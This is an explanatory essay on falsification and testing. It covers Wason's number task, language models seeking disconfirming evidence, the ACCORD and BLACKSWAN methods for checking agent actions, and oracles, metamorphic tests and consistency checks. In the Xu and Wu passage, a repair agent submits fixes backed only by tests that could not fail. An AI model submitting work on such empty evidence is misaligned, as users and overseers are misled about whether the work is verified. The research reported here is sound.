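The partial credit still helped. On 3,000 problems held out from training, the models trained with it solved about 49% on the first attempt, compared with 43% for models rewarded only for complete counterexamples. With nine attempts, the figures were 54% and 47%.

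The researchers also tested the models on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples. A typical problem is to disprove that every continuous function is differentiable. The absolute value function is a counterexample because it is continuous but has a corner at zero. The trained models solved 222 problems on the first attempt, while the best existing model solved 127. General-purpose models did much worse, with DeepSeek-R1 solving 61. A counterexample counted only if the model could also prove it in Lean, so these models may have known more counterexamples than their scores suggest.

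Another test is closer to a system checking its own claims. A system trying to prove a theorem may rely on a false intermediate claim, and finding a counterexample would keep it from wasting more effort. Out of 3,000 problems based on such intermediate claims, the trained models disproved 213 on the first attempt, and the best existing models disproved 144. Both shares are small, but the trained models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters and made mistakes even in simple calculations.

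Much more capable models have since disproved claims that mathematicians had left open. *OEIS Open* (2026) cites OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), the pseudonymous Count Ex Machina writes that AI assistants were "strikingly successful" at constructing counterexamples that year. But announcements of successes don't show how many conjectures a model tried and failed to resolve.

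*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses that problem by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures. A language model reviews each proposed counterexample and labels it "verified", "invalid" or "inconclusive". The reviewer is told to recalculate the decisive quantities from the original definitions instead of relying on the argument supplied with the counterexample. An error in that argument isn't enough for an "invalid" label, because a model can find a real counterexample and still explain it badly.

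## Looking for evidence against a prediction rather than for it

A model that has been told a program is faulty looks for an input that makes the program fail. Without that hint, a tester has to decide which cases to try, and both people and language models often pick cases they expect to confirm what they already believe.

### Wason's number task

The best-known demonstration is psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

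Most students first guessed a narrower rule than Wason's, which was any three numbers in increasing order. One student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets fit, and she announced that each number is two more than the one before. No set that followed her rule could have revealed the mistake, because numbers that increase by 2 are always in increasing order. The set 2, 4, 7 would have revealed it, since it breaks her rule but fits Wason's. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both rules, so the answer would have been "no", as her guess predicted.

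Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number that were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22, of whom 15 had tried no incompatible sets. The 22 also stopped sooner, after 3.7 sets on average compared with 8.0, so impatience may explain part of the difference. Some students held on to a rule even after Wason told them it was wrong. One had announced an ascending series with regular steps, and immediately announced the same rule in longer words.

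### When a test that should succeed refutes the rule

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that Wason's result depends on the true rule being broader than people's guesses. They call a case that the guess predicts will fit a positive test, and a case that it predicts won't fit a negative test. Wason regarded a run of positive tests as a search for confirmation, but a positive test can fail, and then it refutes the guess. Whether this can happen depends on the true rule. For the guess "increasing by 2":

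| True rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (broader than the guess) | 6, 8, 10 fits, as predicted. No positive test can refute the guess. | 2, 4, 7 fits, which refutes the guess. |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess. | 2, 4, 7 doesn't fit, as predicted. No negative test can refute the guess. |
| Three even numbers (overlapping) | 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess. | 4, 6, 2 fits, which refutes the guess. |

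The leap-year function needs both kinds of test at different times. The first version checks only for divisibility by 4, so it is too broad. The year 1900 refutes it, and this is a positive test because the function predicts a leap year. Testing years that the function classifies as ordinary, such as 2023, can never reveal the error. A hasty repair that excludes every century year makes the function too narrow. Only a negative test can then refute it, such as the year 2000, which the function wrongly classifies as ordinary.

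A tester seldom knows whether a guess is too broad or too narrow, but Klayman and Ha show that it is often possible to say which kind of test is more likely to refute it. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases and overlap only partly. The guess then includes as many wrong cases as it leaves out right ones. The wrong inclusions are spread over a share p of the cases and the omissions over a share 1 − p, so

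$$\frac{P(\text{a positive test refutes the guess})}{P(\text{a negative test refutes the guess})} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 web pages contain hate speech, and a classifier flags 100 pages, 40 of them correctly. Checking a random flagged page finds an error 60% of the time. The 60 pages it missed are among 9,900 unflagged ones, so checking a random unflagged page finds an error only about 0.6% of the time. When the target is rare, positive tests, such as checking flagged pages, find errors much more often. Similarly, when researchers paid online workers to find a classifier's errors, the workers at first submitted mostly harmless pages that it had flagged.

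The choice of test also depends on which kind of error is worse. With a serious infectious disease, Klayman and Ha suggest checking people who tested negative, since a missed infection does more harm than an unnecessary treatment. If both kinds of error matter equally, they advise choosing the case most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not the guess predicts that it will fit.

### Language models on the number task

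Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. Each of 80 test games started with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For instance, the numbers 79, 43, 31 are all prime, all positive and in non-increasing order. The model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers to test, learned whether they fit the hidden rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. A game was a success if a second model judged any of the guesses correct.

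The study reports on eleven models, but it counts three Qwen3 models twice, with and without "thinking mode", in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Success ranged from 6% to 73%. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly proposed numbers that fit its current guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find more of the rules.

Thinking mode doesn't follow that pattern. It raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models and lowered their ratio:

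| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by improving the guesses. It might also improve the compatible tests, which can refute a guess that only overlaps the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and answer that most of their own hidden rules are broad, which makes incompatible tests important. But the ratio only counts incompatible tests and doesn't measure how much a model could learn from each one.

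The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists developed for people. Under Think-in-Opposites, the model has to reverse one property of its last test, so three even numbers might lead to three odd ones. Under Dual-Goal, it has to find two rules, one for numbers called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for numbers called MED, which don't. The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which this change of labels helped people a great deal, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated MED as a second rule to discover, so a positive test of a guess about MED was also a negative test of the corresponding guess about DAX.

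Jhaveri and colleagues report that these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models in thinking mode. For the five models without it, the study's results average 19% with the plain prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal. Keeping track of two opposite rules may be too hard for a model that can't work them out before answering.

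Training can make the instructions unnecessary. The researchers had Qwen3 models play games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained the same models to propose similar tests when given only the plain prompt. On new rules, the trained models did about as well as the original models had with the instructions. They also improved on the Blicket test, a puzzle from child psychology in which a machine switches on when certain objects are placed on it. The player has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. On this test, the original models with the instructions still did better than the trained models.

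The training also carried over to competition mathematics. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model that it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems and 40% of a harder set, compared with 33% and 30% for the original model. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a model that only varied its answers more could also score higher. And because the researchers told the model whenever it was wrong, the result doesn't show that it would have reconsidered an answer without being told.

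### Suspecting an action before taking it

When a language model uses software tools for someone, each action involves a prediction that the result will be what the person wanted. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items, and an agent that doesn't check the cart will buy those too. The researchers examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications such as email and shopping. They judged that the agent had never obtained the information it needed in 11 runs and had ignored information it already had in 10.

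The ACCORD method pauses the agent before every write, an action that changes something. A separate checking agent rereads the record so far, looks up missing facts with read-only requests, and approves the write if its details match what it finds. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%.

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a wrong action can pass every check of whether it is right. Asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended, an agent may confirm the amount of the bill and the guest list on the invitation, and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. Their method, BLACKSWAN, makes the agent look for such problems. On the dinner bill, it might go as follows:

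1. **Propose.** The agent writes code that requests a quarter of the bill from each of the four people on the invitation. The system holds the code back because it would change something.

2. **Expect.** The agent states what this action alone should achieve, which is that each person who attended receives a request for an equal share. It doesn't predict the outcome of the whole task, because work still to be done could then look like a fault in this action.

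3. **Suspect.** Before looking anything up, the agent lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong. It must tie each one to a part of the code that the problem would affect. "Someone on the invitation may not have come" belongs to the variable that contains the guest list.

4. **Test.** The agent checks every suspicion against what it has already seen or can find with read-only requests. It searches the messages, finds the cancellation, and marks that suspicion as true.

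If even one suspicion proves true, the agent doesn't carry out the action. It drafts a replacement based on the evidence and repeats the same steps if the replacement would change something. A suspicion doesn't block the action if the evidence rules it out or if only carrying out the action could settle it, as with a possible network failure during the payment request. This check has an advantage over the self-test of a factual answer, because the agent can use the messages and accounts as an oracle that doesn't depend on its own knowledge.

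Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN mainly with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The success rates on AppWorld's 417 harder tasks, with one worked example in the prompt, were:

| Method | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE (written advice drawn from earlier tasks) | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, reimplemented | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, as Jiang and colleagues reported it | 69.8% | not reported |
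| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD, the main method Oh and colleagues compared against, had no public code in late September 2026, so they rebuilt it from its description and filled in some details themselves. Their version scored 6.3 points lower than the original report. They claim a 14.9-point lead over the higher, originally reported figure, which makes the comparison fairer, but the number of worked examples behind that figure is unknown. That number matters because, with thinking turned off, ACCORD's success rate rose from about 55% to 69% as the number of examples grew to three, while BLACKSWAN's varied by only about 3 points. Much of BLACKSWAN's largest lead therefore disappears when ACCORD gets more examples.

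BLACKSWAN also improved the results of three other models. On the harder tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small model, went from 12.2% to 27.6%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest of the three, went from 77.5% to 83.5%. ACCORD lowered the scores of both. In WebShop, a simulated online store, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. In a simulated household, the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement.

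On Qwen3.5-27B and two of the other models, BLACKSWAN completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the same agent without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. ACCORD cost 1.7 to 3.0 times as much as no checking. BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Jiang and colleagues describe ACCORD as approving an action only when all its checks agree, but Oh and colleagues quote an instruction in its prompt to "default to APPROVE", which would help explain why it rejected so few actions.

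BLACKSWAN also looked in more relevant places. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had read anything from the application where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's failures.

The most common error was leaving out a required change, which is hard to catch by checking actions because the missing action is never proposed. With BLACKSWAN, the agent left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 with ACCORD. The difference may be partly due to how the two methods check the action that ends the task, which is the last chance to notice an omission. BLACKSWAN rejected that action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, while ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% and 4.1%. These figures probably understate the value of BLACKSWAN's rejections, because a task that the agent repaired after a rejection counts as a success.

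The method can't resolve a truly ambiguous instruction. If "the attendees" could mean the people at dinner or the people at the concert before it, the messages may not show which is meant, and the agent can raise the same suspicion about one replacement after another. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user when a suspicion keeps returning.

### Fixing the suspicions before the test

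BLACKSWAN differs from ACCORD in several ways, so its lead doesn't show that looking for counterevidence helped. Oh and colleagues therefore varied two features separately, using Qwen3.5-27B with thinking turned off on the harder AppWorld tasks. The agent asked either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. It also either wrote out its list before testing or formed its questions as it went.

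| The agent asks | List fixed before testing | Questions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong added 5.6 points when the agent used a list of questions fixed in advance, but made no difference when it formed its questions during the test. Oh and colleagues compare the fixed list to preregistration in science, where researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. They cite earlier work which found that a model that raises and checks concerns in a single loop tends to raise concerns it predicts will be easy to settle. A fixed list prevents this, and the agent can't skip an awkward item because it must give a verdict on every one.

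The experiment doesn't separate the effect of writing the list down from the effect of committing to it before seeing the evidence. A version that wrote a list but could revise it during the test would help separate them. The 5.6 points also account for less than half of the gap with ACCORD, which scored 69.3% in this comparison. Even the version that sought support for the action and fixed nothing in advance scored 3.3 points above ACCORD, so other differences in design, or in how the researchers rebuilt ACCORD, must have contributed.

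### Popperian instructions without real tests

Many programmers now give coding models reusable instructions, called skills, and some tell the model to follow Popper's method. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) tested a skill that tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests for it, score their severity, and revise. To find out which part of the skill mattered, İşcan compared it with a version that kept only the section headings and with general programming advice of about the same length that never mentioned Popper's ideas.

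Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, wrote eight programs for each of 164 problems under each prompt. Hidden tests then determined whether at least one of the eight was correct:

| Prompt | Problems with a correct program |
|---|---|
| No skill | 34.8% |
| Section headings only | 56.7% |
| Full Popperian skill | 56.7% |
| General programming advice | 54.3% |

Any structured prompt helped a great deal, and the full Popperian procedure did no better than its headings alone. Those headings still contained Popperian terms, but the general advice did nearly as well without them, and the 2.4-point difference is well within what chance would produce. İşcan also asked the small model to pick the best of its eight programs by Popperian criteria. Its picks were no better than random, and 60% of them came from the same position in the list.

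A model this small may be unable to follow the procedure. İşcan repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it solved 95% to 97% of the problems under every prompt, leaving almost no room for improvement. The skill also asked the model only to describe tests, whereas BLACKSWAN requires the agent to look something up. Running real tests isn't enough either. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) found that none of 26 methods for choosing or repairing small models' programs beat taking the first program that passed the visible tests.

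In both sets of results, an instruction to look for errors had no effect by itself, either for the small coding model or for the agent that formed its questions as it went along. The results differ on whether such an instruction can add anything to a good structure. It did for the 27-billion-parameter agent, which had a fixed list and access to new evidence.

### Rechecks that only confirm

Reasoning models check their own work without being prompted to. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this changes anything. They had GPT-5 label the steps in four open models' solutions to mathematics problems. About a third of the steps, and sometimes more, were reflections on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and most of the rest were changes of approach. Between 85% and 95% of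 the rechecks found no error and changed nothing.

That figure alone doesn't show that the rechecks were poor. If 95% of the results were right, a perfect checker would also confirm 95% of them. A checker that missed every error would confirm all of them. The label "confirmatory" covers both correct results and errors that the recheck missed.

Long and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it removed some of the rechecks. They collected past rechecks and labeled whether each had corrected anything. When a model started a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones and, if those had rarely corrected anything, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut the text the models generated by up to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy, so the removed rechecks were contributing little to accuracy.

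The models also didn't concentrate their checking where errors were most likely. All four reflected most often on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME problems in the same study. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks also made up a larger share of the reflections on the easier sets. A recheck usually repeats a calculation or tests a result against the conditions of the problem, with the original reasoning still in context. BLACKSWAN's agent also has its earlier reasoning in context, but it must name a specific way it could be wrong before it looks for evidence, and it can then gather facts that the reasoning didn't include.

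## Deciding whether the prediction really failed

A challenge can't show that a prediction failed until someone knows the right answer. The leap-year function returns true for 1900, but this is a failure only if 1900 was not a leap year, and the function's output can't establish that. Software testers call the difficulty of determining the right answer the "oracle problem". Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains why it is especially hard for language models. Their answers depend so much on wording that a thorough test may need millions of inputs, too many for people to label, and people may not agree on what counts as a correct answer.

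### Five kinds of oracle

An oracle can cause a false alarm by rejecting a right answer, or hide a counterexample by accepting a wrong one.

| Oracle | What it can decide | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | The right output for any valid input | It has a bug, or follows different rules from the claim |
| Proof checker | Whether a proof of a formal statement is valid | The formal statement doesn't match the claim in words |
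| Later observation | Whether a predicted event happened | It comes too late to help, or someone records it wrongly |
| Human judge | Most questions, including ones about meaning | Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another |
| Language model | Any question, quickly and cheaply | It often shares the errors of the model it checks |

Even a widely used reference program can be wrong. The year 1900 was not a leap year, but Microsoft Excel accepts 29 February 1900 as a date because its developers copied an error from an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, to stay compatible with it. A tester who used Excel to check a leap-year function with the same error would conclude that the function is right about 1900.

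A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it can check the wrong statement. Most people who claim that x/x = 1 for every number x mean every number except zero. In the proof language Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so Lean accepts x = 0 as a counterexample to the claim as written.

A later observation can settle whether it rained, but one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

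### A test that needs no right answer

In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which compares a program's answers to related inputs instead of checking each answer separately. Suppose a tester asks a model whether 1900 was a leap year and then asks, in a fresh context, whether February 1900 had 29 days. If the model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, one of the answers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without looking up the correct answer.

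Let y(x) be the right answer to input x, f(x) the model's answer, and x′ the changed input. The argument has three steps:

1. The change leaves the right answer the same, so y(x) = y(x′).
2. The model's answers differ, so f(x) ≠ f(x′).
3. If both answers were right, then f(x) = y(x) = y(x′) = f(x′), which contradicts step 2. At least one answer is therefore wrong.

When an AI system gives two conflicting answers, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase. "Neutral" was right, because a man who is playing music need not be performing for anyone, but a person had to work that out. Exactly one of two conflicting answers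 is wrong on a yes-or-no question, but both can be wrong when there are more possible answers.

A conflict does show that the model was overconfident. Two conflicting answers can't both be right, so the probabilities that each is right can add up to at most 1:

$$c(x) + c(x') \le 1$$

where c is the model's confidence in its answer. If the model reported 97% for each, the total is 194%, and at least one of those figures must be too high. The tester can then send the pair to a more expensive oracle to find out which answer to correct.

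A model passes a consistency test if it makes the same mistake in both answers. For example, the leap-year pattern repeats every 400 years, so a tester could check that a leap-year function gives the same result for any year and the year 400 years later. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 always passes, even though it wrongly returns true for both 1900 and 2300. This is a serious gap when a model tests itself, because confident errors tend to recur when the question is reworded.

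The test can also raise false alarms, because step 1 may be untrue. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations of this kind from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests found a conflict. But when the researchers examined 937 conflicts by hand, they found that only about 60% were real faults. Some false alarms occurred because a paraphrase or misspelling had changed the meaning, and others because two differently worded answers were both acceptable. Tests with human labels found more faults, though the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled ones missed.

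### Chess programs and forecasters

Consistency tests are most useful where nobody can supply the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't reliably say what the rating should be, but even a beginner knows that it shouldn't change when the board is rotated, as long as there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

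The researchers rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Large errors were rare, but a search that evolved positions to increase the difference in ratings found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

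Forecasts pose a similar problem, because the right answer may not exist for years. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. In one case the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to the range that covers both. A bettor could sell a one-dollar bet on the whole range for 81.67 cents and buy one on each half for a total of 78.33 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents. Divided by the three dollars staked, the profit is

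$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.011$$

At least one of the three probabilities must be wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. This difference may explain part of a disagreement in the literature over how consistent models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that logical consistency is already "largely mature" in most models, which would fit the GPT-OSS-120B result but not the Mistral one.

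Across the 15 models, the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A less extreme example, from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), is a forecaster who answers 50% to everything and passes seven of the paper's ten checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%.

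The ten checks also differed in how well they predicted accuracy. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them better. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, accuracy didn't reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adjusting forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. Asking a language model to reconcile related forecasts, without training it for the task, removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest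 consistent set also removed every inconsistency and improved the score by 2.8%.

A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it improved the score by 9.3%, although some violations remained. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. This makes sense, because a conflict alone doesn't show which forecast to change, while the reasoning may reveal that one of them relied on poor evidence.

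### Oracles that the model writes

A system with no outside oracle can ask a model to write one, usually as a set of tests. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write a program for each problem, write ten tests from the problem description, and revise the program if it failed any test.

On HumanEval, a set of basic programming problems, about 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right. But a single wrong output can reject a correct program, and all of the expected outputs were right for only 59% of the problems. The share of problems each model solved, before and after two rounds of revision with details of the failed tests, was:

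| Model | HumanEval (basic) | MBPP (basic) | LiveCodeBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% → 91.5% | 91.5% → 92.6% | 46.0% → 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% → 87.2% | 92.6% → 92.1% | 55.8% → 49.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% → 73.8% | 84.4% → 80.2% | 30.2% → 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% → 83.5% | 84.7% → 85.4% | 35.8% → 32.0% |

The fault was in the tests, not in revising itself. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised its HumanEval programs using the benchmark's own tests, its score rose from 94.5% to 97.6%.

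Chen and colleagues explain the difference between benchmarks by how often the first program is right. On basic problems it usually is, so a failed test more often means that the test is wrong. On LiveCodeBench most first programs are wrong, so a failed test is more likely to reflect a real error in the program. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse for LiveCodeBench, but the explanation only makes sense this way.) This explanation accounts for GPT-4o's gain, but the other three models did worse on LiveCodeBench too. When the models were told only that the program had failed, without seeing the possibly wrong expected output, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing and Qwen2.5-Coder lost less. Llama 3 lost 2.4 percentage points either way.

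These three models did even better when they were given no verdict. In another experiment, the models saw how the program's variables changed as it ran on a test input, but not the expected output, and had to judge for themselves whether anything was wrong. All four improved on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points after two rounds. These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably write better tests.

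*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) measured how often a model's oracle rejects a right answer. The study used 100 problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each problem had a correct solution and a reference program that states the conditions a solution must satisfy. Five models wrote code to check solutions and also reviewed the reference program in words. The checking code rejected the correct solution in 14.7% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 26.0% for the other models. The written reviews wrongly found fault with the reference program in 28.3% to 73.0% of cases.

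Written reviews therefore seem much less reliable, though the comparison isn't exact because judging a whole program is harder than judging one solution. The experiment also included only correct answers, so code that accepted everything would have had a perfect score, and the results don't show how many wrong answers each oracle would accept.

A faulty oracle can still help if the system doesn't treat its verdict as final. When Song and Cohen used the checking code to revise and choose programs, Qwen3-Next solved 77.7% of the problems, about the same as the 78.0% it solved without that code. It solved 82.3% when other instances of the model looked for mistakes in the checking code and then voted on which program to keep.

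Some model-written tests are useless because they can't fail. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, describe an agent that must fix how a program formats dates for different countries, but tests only whether the output is text. The faulty program would also pass that test. The researchers took the tests GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing real software and reran them on the original, faulty code. Of the passing results they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about the bug, mostly because the test also passed on the faulty code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its repair with no better evidence than these uninformative results.

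Before relying on an oracle, a tester can try it on one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong, an approach suggested by Xu and Wu's method. For a leap-year oracle, these could be a correct function and one that returns true for every year. An oracle that rejects the first or accepts the second needs repair, but one that passes both checks could still be wrong about 1900.

### Is 1500 a counterexample?

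Even a perfect oracle can't settle a dispute about what the claim covers. The leap-year function returns true for 1500. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582, and the earlier Julian calendar had a leap year every four years without exception. The verdict depends on what the person who asked for the function meant:

| What the claim covers | Was 1500 a leap year? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
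| Years since the Gregorian calendar began | Doesn't matter | 1500 is outside the claim |
| All years, with the Gregorian rule extended backwards | No | 1500 is a counterexample |
| All years, by the calendar in use at the time | Yes | The function is right about 1500 |

If the claim is about the calendar in use at the time, a function that follows the Gregorian rule is wrong about 1500, which was a leap year in the Julian calendar. Some cases also depend on the country. Britain kept the Julian calendar until 1752, so February 1700 had 29 days in London and 28 in Paris.

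The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied disputes like this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula states that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos's characters respond to this counterexample in several ways, and each response has an equivalent for the leap-year function and 1900.

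In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, one character defends Euler's formula for polyhedra by insisting that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, and he changes the definition whenever someone finds another exception. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A model does the same if it predicts that every year divisible by four is a leap year, then dismisses 1900 as "not a normal year". No counterexample can refute a claim defended this way, but each new exclusion makes the claim less informative.

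Another limits the claim to cases that seem safe, such as solids with no holes or dents. For the function, this would mean claiming only that it is right for the years 1901 to 2099. The new claim is true, but it leaves out many other years for which the function is right, and it doesn't explain the failure.

Lakatos favored going back to the proof to find the step that the counterexample breaks. The proof of Euler's formula removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. The theorem is then restricted to polyhedra that can be flattened this way. The faulty step in the leap-year function is the assumption that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Examining that assumption reveals the exceptions, century years not divisible by 400, and the function can be corrected to exclude them.

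### When something other than the prediction is wrong

A failed test can also be the fault of something other than the prediction. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the expected result also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point beyond physics in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. If hypothesis T and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a result O, and O doesn't occur, then

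$$\neg O \Rightarrow \neg T \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n$$

At least one of them is false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

In a self-test, T is the prediction, and the assumptions are that the challenge meets the claim's conditions, that the system ran the right version of the program, that the oracle is right, and that the comparison between the two answers is sound. For example, Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, so a correct leap-year function would fail a test against it for that year, and a system that used Excel as its oracle would then introduce an error into the function. Step 1 of the metamorphic argument, that the change leaves the right answer the same, is another such assumption.

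Blaming an assumption can be legitimate. In the 1840s Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet, and calculated where an unknown one should be. Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, but nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein showed that the fault was in Newton's theory. Both explanations were reasonable because astronomers could check them. A system that blames the oracle should also check that explanation, for example by looking up 1900 in an independent almanac.

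### Fixing the claim before the test

Most of these disputes are easier to settle before anyone has seen a failure. The tester can write down four things before the first challenge:

1. **The conditions.** Someone should be able to check them from the input alone, without seeing the model's answer. "A whole number from 1583 to 9999" passes this test, and "a normal year" doesn't.

2. **The standard for a right answer.** For the function, this means choosing a calendar. For a claim such as "the Nile is the longest river in the world", it means choosing how to measure a river, because the Amazon is longer by some methods.

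3. **The oracle.** The tester should also name a second, independent one for disputed results.

4. **The treatment of unclear cases.** If the conditions don't settle whether an input counts, the result is neither a pass nor a failure. The tester should ask the person who needs the answer.

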